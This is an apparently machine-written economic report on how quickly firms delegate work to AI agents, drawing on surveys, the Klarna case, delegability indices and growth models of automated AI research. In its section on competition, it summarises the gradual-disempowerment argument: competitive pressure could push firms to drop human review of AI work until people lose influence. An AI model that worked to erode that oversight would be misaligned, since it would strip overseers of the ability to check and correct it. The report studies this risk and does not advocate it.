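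Two other findings fit the view that reorganising comes first. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) links AI investment to productivity growth in recent years but not in the decade before. It traces the gains to organisation capital, the lasting knowledge a firm builds up about how to do its own work. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the plants that used AI tended to have modern cloud systems and structured management already.

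Brynjolfsson argues that an upswing in productivity has begun across the economy. He estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, as Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. He calls this the "harvest phase" but wants to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. He also co-founded an AI consulting firm, according to The Decoder. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation. One year of strong growth can't settle whether AI is responsible, because productivity also rises when firms hire little for unrelated reasons.

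### How ready firms say they are

Between April and June 2026, Deloitte (2026) surveyed 501 senior managers and executives in the United States directly involved in their organisation's plans for AI agents. Every organisation was at least piloting agents, so these organisations are further along with agents than the average firm.

Only 16% described their business processes as prepared for agents, and 5% as highly prepared. Even among those already running agents across many departments, only 46% called their processes prepared. The obstacles to expanding that leaders named most often were company data that isn't unified and accessible (72%), the inability to trust and govern agents (70%) and the cost and complexity of connecting them to other systems (67%).

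Many firms therefore add agents to the processes they already have, as factory owners did with their first electric motors. Deloitte calls this layering. An AI architect at a healthcare company explained that the firm had to show a return within three to six months: "Today, we cannot do redesign. It is too expensive". This is a version of the J-curve problem, since a manager who must show a profit within months can't accept a dip that lasts until next year.

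Leaders still expect fast change. In Deloitte's survey, 31% expected at least half of their processes to be redesigned around AI agents within two years, and 74% expected this within four. By comparison, American factories took about four decades to reorganise around electricity. Half of the leaders also thought their organisations were spending too little on preparing staff. The forecasts may be too optimistic, because the respondents run these projects and Deloitte sells advice on them.

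A larger Deloitte survey also found that many more firms had sped up work with AI than had reorganised it. Of the 3,500 business leaders surveyed in 25 countries, 81% said AI had made decisions and work faster, but only 15% had substantially redesigned jobs around it (van der Ceelen, 2026, *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt*). In some organisations, employees finish their part sooner, but the work then goes through the same approvals as before.

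### Klarna's customer service

Sometimes a firm delegates a lot of work quickly and then changes its mind. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two thirds of the company's total. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, satisfied customers as well as human agents did, and cut the time customers took to solve a problem from 11 minutes to under two.

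In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely, and he promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

Many people took this as proof that the AI had failed, but Klarna never stopped using it. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff, more than at the start. Klarna had stopped trying to delegate as many conversations as possible and instead delegated most of them, with people as a backup. All these figures come from Klarna, which had reason to make its AI look good because it was preparing to sell shares to the public for much of this time.

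The mistake is understandable, because Klarna could measure the cost of each chat on the first day, but it takes much longer to notice that some customers have stopped coming back.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself sooner. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and that managers were having to answer phones. The bank apologised in August and let the staff keep their jobs. It seems to have overestimated how many calls the system would handle, which a longer trial alongside the existing staff might have revealed.

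Reversals like these slow delegation, but other firms learn from them which parts of a job an agent can't yet take over. The reversals reduce growth only a little if firms correct course within a year or so, but would reduce it more if one bad experience discouraged a whole industry from delegating for a decade.

### Why AI could spread faster than electricity did

A factory that switched to electricity needed motors, wiring and often a new building, whereas an office that adopts AI already has the computers and internet connection. AI agents are software, so when a developer improves one, every user can have the new version the same day. This advantage is smaller for physical work, where firms still need robots and perhaps new buildings.

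People can also instruct an agent in plain language. A bookkeeper who cannot program can tell an agent how she sorts invoices, whereas few factory workers could have designed a wiring plan.

The third difference is that AI may help firms reorganise, which has no real precedent. An agent can read ten years of emails to find out how a firm really approves expenses, write the procedures down and connect the firm's old systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under researchers' direction, bases the case for rapid spread mainly on this possibility. Very capable systems might adapt to each workplace and remove the obstacles to their own use, so the history of slower technologies would no longer be a guide. The report also gives the opposing case, that approvals, liability and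 organisational change take time however capable the AI is, and that rapid sign-ups are weak evidence of deep use.

The work that AI can't shorten limits how much it can speed up a reorganisation. Suppose rebuilding a firm takes five years, with 60% of that time spent on technical work such as cleaning data and connecting systems, and 40% on agreeing who does what, retraining people and winning over managers. If AI cuts the technical part by 90%, the rebuild takes 2.3 years. Even if the technical part took no time, the rebuild would still take two years. AI might shorten the rest as well, for example by training staff, but a department head who doesn't want to lose half her team can still reject a well-written plan.

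### New firms don't have to persuade old ones

An economy can change how it works even if most of its existing firms don't. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that few existing American shops became much more productive in the 1990s, and that almost all productivity growth in retail came from new shops replacing less productive ones that closed.

AI-built firms could replace older ones in the same way, and simple arithmetic shows how long it would take. Suppose they have 1% of a market and grow faster than the rest by a constant amount g each year, measured in logarithms. A gap of 0.3, or 30 points, means that their sales rise 1.35 times as fast as everyone else's: if the rest stay flat, the new firms grow by 35% a year. The ratio of their sales to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and has to reach 1 to 1, so they need

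ln 99 / g ≈ 4.6 / g

years to take half of the market.

| Growth gap per year | Years from 1% to half the market | Years from 1% to 90% | Years from 0.1% to half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 46 | 68 | 69 |
| 30 points | 15 | 23 | 23 |
| 100 points | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Online shopping is a real-world comparison. According to the US Census Bureau, it made up 0.6% of American retail sales at the end of 1999 and about 16% in 2024, which means online sales grew on average about 14 percentage points a year faster than other retail sales. At that pace, the online share would take 33 years to rise from 1% to 50%, even though customers could switch with a few clicks and the new firms included Amazon.

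Replacement also raises productivity slowly at first. Suppose the new firms produce three times as much per worker as the old ones. Once they have half the market, the industry needs two thirds as much labour for the same output, so output per worker has risen by 50%. With a gap of 30 points, this takes 15 years, so output per worker grows by about 2.7% a year. Over the next seven years or so, as the new firms' market share rises from 50% to 90%, it grows by about 7% a year.

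Some firms built around AI have grown far faster than 100 points a year. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had about $100 million in annualised revenue in January 2025 and said in November that it had passed $1 billion. It had roughly 300 employees, so its annualised revenue was over $3 million per employee. The payments company Stripe reported that the top 100 AI companies among its customers took 24 months to reach $5 million in annualised revenue, compared with 37 months for the top 100 companies selling online software.

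These examples are weak evidence that new firms will replace old ones, partly because they include only successful companies. The companies also sell AI, often to the old firms they are supposed to replace, so their growth shows how much AI other firms are buying. Better evidence would be an accounting practice or an insurer that used AI to win customers from its rivals year after year.

Revenue per employee is misleading too, because it ignores what a company pays others. If a firm takes in $3 million per employee but pays $2 million of that to the developers of the AI models it uses, each employee accounts for only $1 million of output. Klarna reported revenue of about $1.1 million per employee in late 2025, after its workforce had nearly halved in three years. Many of its customer service agents worked for outside contractors, so they were never counted as employees.

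The growth gap would probably shrink over time, because old firms copy what works or buy the newcomers, and the easiest customers switch first. New firms face the same laws as old ones. Doctronic was built around AI, but doctors in Utah were still approving its prescription renewals nine months into the trial. And competition hardly reaches tax offices, courts or the only hospital in a small town, because no new firm can take over their work if they are slow.

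### When competition pushes people to delegate too much

Competition can speed up delegation, but it could also push people to delegate more than they want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want. A firm that keeps people in charge on principle has higher costs and decides more slowly, so it loses business to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a series of individually sensible decisions could permanently cost people their influence over their future, even if no AI system rebels.

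The trap can arise even between two small firms. Suppose two accounting practices compete, and each can either have a partner review every set of accounts its AI agent prepares or send them out unchecked. Checked work costs more, but unchecked errors slowly damage the public's trust in all accountants. The table shows one practice's yearly profit under these made-up assumptions.

| | The rival reviews everything | The rival stops reviewing |
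| --- | --- | --- |
| This practice reviews everything | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| This practice stops reviewing | $140,000 | $70,000 |

This practice earns more if it stops reviewing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both stop and earn $70,000 each, instead of the $100,000 each would earn if both kept reviewing.

Competition also punishes bad delegation, but only when customers notice the harm and blame the right firm. Klarna brought people back because it wanted to keep its customers. In the example of the two practices, though, the damage to public trust falls on both equally.

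Critics can also point out that people can delegate work without giving up control. Shareholders own companies that managers run, and people could likewise own AI systems that act faithfully on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that faithful AI systems would be enough, because each could serve its owner well while competition between the owners still produced an outcome none of them wanted. Ownership also depends on laws, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less need to please voters. And many people own no shares.

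The trap also disappears if a rule binds everyone. If the law or the profession required a partner to review every set of accounts, both practices would be back at $100,000 each. Licensing rules have done something like this for decades, though they also protect the incomes of the people they cover. Such rules work less well between countries, because no common authority can stop one country from dropping the rule to win business.

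The worry is premature for most firms in 2026. Only 16% of the leaders in Deloitte's survey call their processes prepared for agents, so slow reorganisation is holding delegation back more than competition is pushing it forward. This does not refute Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument concerns AI that is better and cheaper than people at most work. Similar pressure has already appeared at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where human review became rarer as engineers worked towards a target of doubled output, although the pressure there came from the firm's own management.

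If competitive pressure grows, people's stated preferences will not reliably predict how much they delegate. Someone who says in a survey that she wants to approve every major decision may keep doing so only until a competitor stops. The share of tasks that people keep would then fall faster than the surveys suggest, and growth would speed up partly because people had given up decisions they wanted to keep.

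## How much has been delegated so far, and what limits it

*The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) points out that there is no comparable worldwide data on tasks delegated to AI. Researchers instead count things that are easier to observe: firms that use AI, conversations in which a user hands over a whole task, and files in which people tell an agent how to do a job.

### How many firms use AI

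The best regular count comes from a US Census Bureau survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by a health care consultant, collects the results. The share of firms that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 25.0% at the start of November 2026. At that pace, nearly eight points a year, half of American firms would use AI by early 2030.

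The survey question has changed twice. Until November 2025 it covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 9% of firms said yes in mid-2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that this share was growing by 68% a year. At that pace it would have reached about 11% by mid-November, so broadening the question probably added around six points. Since October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces this change to an executive order. The new name seems to have made little difference, since the share was 24.6% just before the change and 24.2% just after it.

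The 25% figure gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 41% used AI by October, compared with 21 to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that around the end of 2025, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Real-Time Population Survey asks individuals about their own work.

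| Survey | Who answered | What counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census, early November 2026 | US firms with employees, each counted equally | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25% |
| Census, around the end of 2025 | The same, weighted by number of workers | The same | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | US individuals | Generative AI used for work | 41% |
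| Yotzov and colleagues, published in 2026 | Executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Graduates of its own programme | The business uses AI | 86% |

The small firms in Goldman's survey use AI at about four times the rate of small firms in the Census survey. Their owners had signed up for a business course, and such owners are probably keener on new tools than most.

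Figures for agents are lower. A compilation by the software company Fullstory, *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), quotes a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. In that survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents reported any positive effect on operating profit. In the Goldman survey, 86% of the owners who used AI relied on chatbots and 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). The owners using agents were about 15% of all respondents.

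### Why a share of firms is not a share of tasks

Suppose 32% of workers work at firms that use AI. If a third of those workers use an agent, and the agent takes over a tenth of their tasks, people have delegated about 1% of all tasks. If all the remaining firms then bought their staff chatbots, the share of firms using AI would rise to 100%, but the share of tasks delegated would not change. Once nearly every firm uses AI, the Census figure will stop rising, but delegation may still be speeding up.

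Firms' reports suggest that little of their AI use is delegation. According to *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, The Culled Criterion's AI-assisted news summary of the working paper, two thirds of the firms using AI mainly augmented workers' tasks, and only 2% reported job cuts because of it.

Yotzov and colleagues found that most executives they surveyed used AI regularly, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Hours of use are a poor measure of delegation, since an agent can work all afternoon on an instruction that took two minutes to write. But nine in ten of the executives also reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years, which would be strange if agents were already doing much of the work.

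### Conversations and instruction files

Anthropic's Economic Index measures delegation more directly, because the company classifies conversations with its Claude models by how much of the task the user hands over. In a "directive" conversation, the user gives Claude a whole task and takes the result with little discussion. The share of such conversations rose from 27% in early 2025 to 39% in August. Automation, which also includes conversations in which the user only passes back error messages and similar feedback, accounted for 49% of conversations in August. It had slipped to about 45% by November, so the trend over the year was upwards but unsteady. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate far more, with automation making up 77% of their use in Anthropic's September 2025 report.

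These are shares of conversations with one company's product, and a request for a birthday poem counts as much as a request for a contract. A conversation counted as automated may still leave the user with an hour of correcting what Claude wrote. Delegation can also grow while the share stays flat. If 45% of conversations are automated both this year and next, but the number of conversations triples, people delegate three times as much.

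Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked for evidence that people had built AI into their routines. Many agents can read "skill" files, in which a user describes what the agent should do, when and how. A dataset of public skill files on GitHub held 3.8 million in July 2026. Lee and colleagues kept 887,568 that had usable English descriptions of work. They used software to measure how close each description was in meaning to about 18,000 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. An occupation scores highly if its tasks resemble the skill files.

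Computer programmers have the highest score (0.191), management consultants the third highest, and oral surgeons the lowest (0.041). The scores only rank occupations, so a score of 0.191 doesn't mean that agents do 19% of a programmer's work.

The ranking has weaknesses too. Lee and colleagues average each task's similarity over all the files, so a task scores highly if it resembles the typical skill file. A thousand excellent files for dental billing would barely affect a billing clerk's score, because they would be about 0.1% of the total. Industrial production managers rank seventh, above database administrators, which may reflect the general wording of their task descriptions more than the use of agents in factories. Publishing a file also doesn't mean that anyone runs it, and a bank that has automated its compliance work is unlikely to publish the instructions.

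### What agents could take over

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño built the Agent Delegability Index to estimate what agents could do across 18,796 O*NET tasks. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, separately assigned each task to one of the four levels of delegation, assuming agents without robots. Each model also estimated how much of the working time an agent could take over and how long a person needs for the task, and identified the barriers to delegating it.

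Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used the lower level when the two models disagreed, which happened for about a third of the tasks. This put 26% of tasks at no meaningful role for an agent, 24% at augmentation, 48% at partial delegation and 2% at full delegation. They then weighted each task by its importance and frequency within its occupation, and each occupation by how many people work in it across 146 countries. This gives the headline figures of 35.2% for partial delegation or above and 2.5% for full delegation.

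The delegable share of work is 22.5% in low-income countries, 48.7% in high-income countries and 51.9% in the United States. It is lower in poor countries because more people there farm, build or sew. These figures are weighted by number of workers rather than by wages. Office workers earn more than farm labourers, so delegable tasks probably make up a larger share of world output than of world working time.

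Different barriers dominate in different kinds of work, and one task can face several:

| Barrier | Where it is most common | Share of task weight it affects there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The task needs a body | Manual and service work | 72–94% |
| The agent would need systems, data or places it can't normally reach | Office work | 64–74% |
| In-person trust, care or persuasion | Managers and professionals | 50–52% |
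| Law, licence or liability requires a person | Professionals | 45% |

Clerical work has few trust or liability barriers (11% for liability), so clerks have by far the largest share of fully delegable work. Tasks that take a person about 12 minutes were the most likely to be fully delegated. Longer tasks usually contain at least one step that needs a person.

The headline figure depends heavily on which model rates the tasks and what instructions it gets. The figure would be 35.3% with Sonnet's ratings alone and 51.4% with Haiku's alone. When the instructions described Sonnet as a coding agent with tools, it rated 57% of a 1,500-task sample at partial delegation or above, up from 38%.

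People disagreed with the models mostly about full delegation. A group led by Jiménez Londoño, with student raters, rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers. They thought agents could do 50 of them completely, but the models rated 42 of those 50 as only partly delegable. The disagreement was almost entirely about whether someone still has to check the result. If a check is often unnecessary, the true share of fully delegable work could be several times higher than 2.5%, though the sample isn't a cross-section of all work, so its share of one in six can't replace that figure.

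The ratings also mix ability with legal rules. Raters had to judge what agents could technically do, regardless of the law, but Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño keep the radiologist's report below full delegation because a licensed person must sign it. Some of the gap between 35.2% and 2.5% therefore reflects law and liability rather than a lack of skill.

### The pace that growth would need

At σ = 0.3, sustaining the American growth rate since 1950 requires people to delegate about 1.7% of their remaining tasks each year, and faster growth requires more. Dividing what the agents of October 2026 can do by these rates shows how long they could sustain each growth rate if they never improved.

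| Growth per year | Share of remaining tasks people must hand over each year | Time to use up the work agents can fully do (2.5%) | Time to use up all the working time agents could take over (29.5%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4% | 1.7% | 18 months | 21 years |
| 4.5% | 3.0% | 10 months | 11 years |
| 10% | 6.5% | 5 months | 5 years |
| 30% | 17% | 7 weeks | 2 years |

The 29.5% is the models' estimate of working time across all tasks, including those an agent can only partly do. It probably overstates what people could hand over, since supervising and checking use up some of the time saved. The two right-hand columns imply very different limits on growth. If only complete handovers count, 10% growth would exhaust the abilities of 2026's agents within months, so it can't last unless agents keep improving quickly. If partial handovers count, existing agents could support years of fast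 growth, and the limit is how soon people reorganise their work to use them.

How fast people are delegating work to AI is uncertain. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated from their Real-Time Population Survey that by August 2025 generative AI was saving American workers about 1.6% of their total working hours. That is about 0.6% a year since ChatGPT's release, or about a third of the rate at which people have handed tasks to machines of every kind since 1950. The estimate relies on workers' own reports of their time, and it includes time saved when AI helps with a task without taking it over. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure for 2026 is probably higher.

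Productivity statistics don't show a surge that clearly comes from AI. Brynjolfsson's estimate of productivity growth in 2025 is about 1.3 percentage points above the past decade's average. By the formula behind the table, AI could account for all of that difference only if people had delegated an extra 0.9% of their remaining tasks in one year. That is more than half the saving that Bick, Blandin and Deming attribute to generative AI since its beginning. It is also hard to reconcile with nine in ten executives noticing no effect at their own firms. AI probably explains at most part of the increase.

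The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. If they are right, growth will be faster than before but far below 10%.

### Two explanations for slow uptake

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, calculates the share of tasks that firms automate by multiplying the share AI could do by the fraction of those that firms hand over. Chen assumes that in the long run AI can do 60% of tasks and firms adopt it for 80% of those, so firms automate 48% of all tasks. People agree that the automated share is small today, and the main dispute about delegation is which of the two numbers makes it small.

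Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the limit is how much work people hand over to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI methods can improve quickly while useful products take longer, and that adoption takes longer still, because people, organisations and institutions can change only so fast. They expect the economic effects to take decades, especially in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

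Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks that AI's missing abilities explain most of why people don't delegate more to it. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), he argues that firms would adopt a true digital worker faster than they hire people, because it could read all of a company's documents in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy, and the firm wouldn't risk a bad hire. Firms pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, so if AI could replace them, its developers would earn far more than they do. The missing ability he stresses most is learning on the job. After six months, an employee knows which client hates phone calls and which spreadsheet is wrong, whereas a model mostly starts each task without that experience.

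The two views predict different things:

| | If people and institutions set the pace | If missing abilities set the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After a much better model appears | Delegation rises smoothly | Delegation jumps |
| Delegation is deepest | Where rules are light and organisations flexible | Wherever agents can do the whole job |
| When an agent can do a job well | Most firms take years to use it | Most firms use it within months |

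### Does use follow ability?

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had predicted that middle-income countries would use AI less than their mix of jobs allows, but they found no such gap. Across 101 countries, the share of work that could be delegated to AI had a correlation of 0.86 with Claude use per working-age adult. At face value, this supports Patel, because it suggests people use AI roughly as much as their jobs permit and differences between national institutions matter little.

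National income may explain much of the correlation between countries' delegability and their Claude use. Richer countries have more office work, and their people can more easily afford computers and AI subscriptions. Income alone explains 71% of the differences in delegability, a correlation of about 0.84. If income were as closely related to Claude use, delegability and use would correlate at about 0.7 even if jobs had no effect of their own on use.

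The correlation also doesn't measure how much work countries have delegated. It would be just as high if every country delegated only a hundredth of what it could. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño caution that they counted conversations instead of delegated work, and that the conversations came from a product of the company whose models rated the tasks.

Occupations are a better test because there are more of them and they differ more within a country. Across occupations, delegability and Claude use correlate at 0.69. Lee and colleagues compare several measures of AI's reach, including how far a language model with suitable software could speed up each occupation's tasks. The median occupation scores 0.52 on that measure and almost zero on Claude use. This looks like the wide gap between ability and use that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Patel could reply that speeding up a task is different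 from doing it, and that the gap shows how much of the work still needs a person.

Skill files match AI's abilities more closely than conversations do. Lee and colleagues' scores correlate at 0.56 with a measure of what AI could learn to do and at only 0.26 with Claude use. This fits Patel's view, since writing instructions for an agent is worth the effort only if the agent can do the task.

But the pattern doesn't hold at the top of the labour market. Lee and colleagues compared occupations whose tasks AI tools could help with equally. Better-paid occupations had higher scores among those that need a bachelor's degree or less, but lower scores among those that need a master's or more. Lee and colleagues offer two explanations and can't choose between them. Senior professionals' work may be hard to describe in advance, which would limit what agents can do. Or these professionals may have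 enough control over their work to decide how quickly to turn it into routines, which is the kind of limit Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The scores may also be lower because professionals such as surgeons and judges seldom publish files on GitHub.

### Is a missing login a missing ability?

The most common barrier to delegating office work is lack of access. An agent can't reconcile a bank account without a login, which a manager could provide in minutes. This seems to be an obstacle that people create, and Narayanan and Kapoor would count it as slow institutional change.

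But the same manager gives a new bookkeeper a login on the first day, trusting her to stop if something looks odd and to remember next month what she learned this month. If the manager refuses the agent a login because it lacks these habits, the obstacle is the agent's abilities, as Patel would say. If she would refuse even an agent as careful as the bookkeeper, because the firm's insurer or security department won't allow it, the obstacle is institutional. Surveys of what firms let agents do, such as those by PYMNTS and VentureBeat, record the same refusal in both cases.

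Cases where AI can clearly do the job are more informative. Several large American cities still keep out Waymo's cars despite their safety record, and doctors in Utah still approve every prescription renewal that Doctronic's AI recommends, though they usually agree with it. Officials decide how fast AI is adopted in both cases. This counts against the claim that people quickly start using any machine that can do the job, though Patel's argument is mainly about office workers in firms that are free to choose.

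Software supports Patel's view. Coding agents are good, programmers can usually undo mistakes, and no licence is required. At the company that He and colleagues studied, merged changes per developer roughly doubled within a year. But even in software, users seem to lag behind what the agents can do, since the longest stretches that Anthropic's coding agent worked grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model.

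If firms adopt AI more slowly than their managers forecast, they may be running into obstacles they hadn't foreseen, though this is weak evidence. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, as described by TechInformed, compares the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that did so six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by only 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), forecasts made between December 2025 and May 2026 never went above 23%, and actual use had passed that by the autumn. Firms no longer seem to run into unforeseen obstacles when they start using AI, but they may still do so when they try to delegate whole tasks, which the survey doesn't cover.

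In a survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later date also requires economic deployment. That would imply a 69-year adoption lag, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions, so the gap more likely shows how strongly such forecasts depend on wording. Sarma and colleagues note that framing can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

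### How much each side explains

For whole tasks, Patel's explanation fits 2026 better. If agents can fully do only a few percent of the world's work, even eager managers couldn't delegate much more than that, and people have to check results partly because agents aren't reliable enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation fits better for parts of tasks. The models' ratings suggest that agents could take over nearly 30% of working time, but American workers reported saving only 1.6% in August 2025. Even if that saving has tripled since, it would be only a sixth of what the ratings suggest is possible. Checking takes up some of the difference, and the models may have rated agents too optimistically, but the gap is probably too large for these to explain all of it.

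The balance could change as agents improve, and growth would then depend heavily on which explanation holds. Suppose that agents can do 60% of people's tasks completely, that AI supplies unlimited input on those tasks, and that the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ = 0.3, output rises 3.7-fold. If firms hand over the work within five years, as Patel's view suggests for most office jobs, output grows by 30% a year, fast enough to count as explosive. If they take 30 years, closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it grows by about 4.5% a year.

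## Delegation inside AI companies and the research feedback loop

Even if most firms take decades to delegate work to AI, growth might accelerate because AI developers can delegate AI research to their own models sooner. Better models would then do better research, which would produce still better models. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a passage by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who accepted that laws and social choices could slow the use of AI in medicine and law. He thought automating AI research would be "enough" anyway, because automated researchers would quickly solve whatever else stood in the way.

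Inside AI companies, the people who decide whether to delegate are engineers who build AI and can usually undo its mistakes. But their decisions speed up growth only if the research feedback loop is strong enough to keep going and other people build and buy what it produces.

### When a research loop speeds up growth

Erdil and Besiroglu describe the loop with two equations. Output is

Y = A × K^β

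where A is the level of technology and K is everything that investment can expand, such as machines and computers. If K rises by 1%, output rises by about β percent. Technology grows at a rate proportional to

A^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is the input to research. The exponent λ measures how much extra input speeds up research, and φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology improves. In the long run, a 1% rise in research input raises A by λ/φ percent. Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate of 0.32 for the American economy, so doubling the research input eventually raises A by about 25%.

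Now suppose that AI can do research and production work, so that investment can expand the inputs to both. Doubling them all multiplies output by 2^β directly and by a further 2^0.32 through better technology. Output more than doubles if

λ/φ + β > 1

which requires β to exceed 0.68. Each doubling of inputs then leaves more than twice as much to invest in the next round, so growth accelerates. If AI and machines can do everything, β is close to 1, because a second copy of every factory and its AI workers should double production.

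While people do most of the work, β is only about a third, because workers earn about two thirds of income. If AI did all the research and nothing else, the sum would be 0.33 + 0.32 = 0.65, which is too low. To raise β to 0.68, AI would have to take over about half of the work people are now paid to do. The real requirement is probably higher, because this formula ignores weak links.

The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their review of growth models that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research. They find that automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it alone.

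### Research fields that feed one another

The figure of 0.32 lumps all research together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models several research sectors that help one another. For instance, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more software research.

Links like these can sustain an acceleration that no field could sustain alone. Suppose that making software 1% better increases its yearly improvement by 0.6%, and that the same is true of chips. Growth in each field then slows, because the yearly improvement has to rise by at least 1% to keep the growth rate from falling. But if making chips 1% better also increases the yearly improvement in software by 0.5%, and better software does the same for chips, then making both 1% better increases each field's yearly improvement by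 1.1%, and growth accelerates.

Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result means only that nothing in the model stops the acceleration before then. They find that bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

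The public would have to delegate very little for this to happen. The 5% is about three times the share of working hours that generative AI was saving Americans in August 2025. The harder condition is full automation of software research, which no company has achieved. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same four economists, adds that the boost to the wider economy depends on people using the new intelligence throughout it.

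### How much research AI companies have delegated

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that the company's model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic measured this on a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI does all the work.

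| Level | What AI does | What a person does | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below AL3 | Smaller parts of the work, or nothing | Most of the work | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large chunks of the work | Directs it closely | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a general instruction | Supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Everything, from finding the problem to deploying the solution | Nothing | None |

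Work at AL4 is only partly delegated, because a person still supervises it. AL5 goes beyond full delegation, because the AI would also choose the problem.

The company based these shares on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to make the ratings. The scale is also new, and Epoch AI, which has rated more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5, calls the list its best first attempt. The rise from 1% to 26% is probably too large to be an artefact of the method, but it measures only who does the work, not how much faster the work gets done.

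OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. The trade site Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI's figures are self-reported.

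Human attention already limits these agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer, decide or approve something. Without that waiting, the same agents could do up to five times as much. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint on new code. The software company that He and colleagues studied hit the same limit, but Anthropic is better equipped than almost any other firm to get around it.

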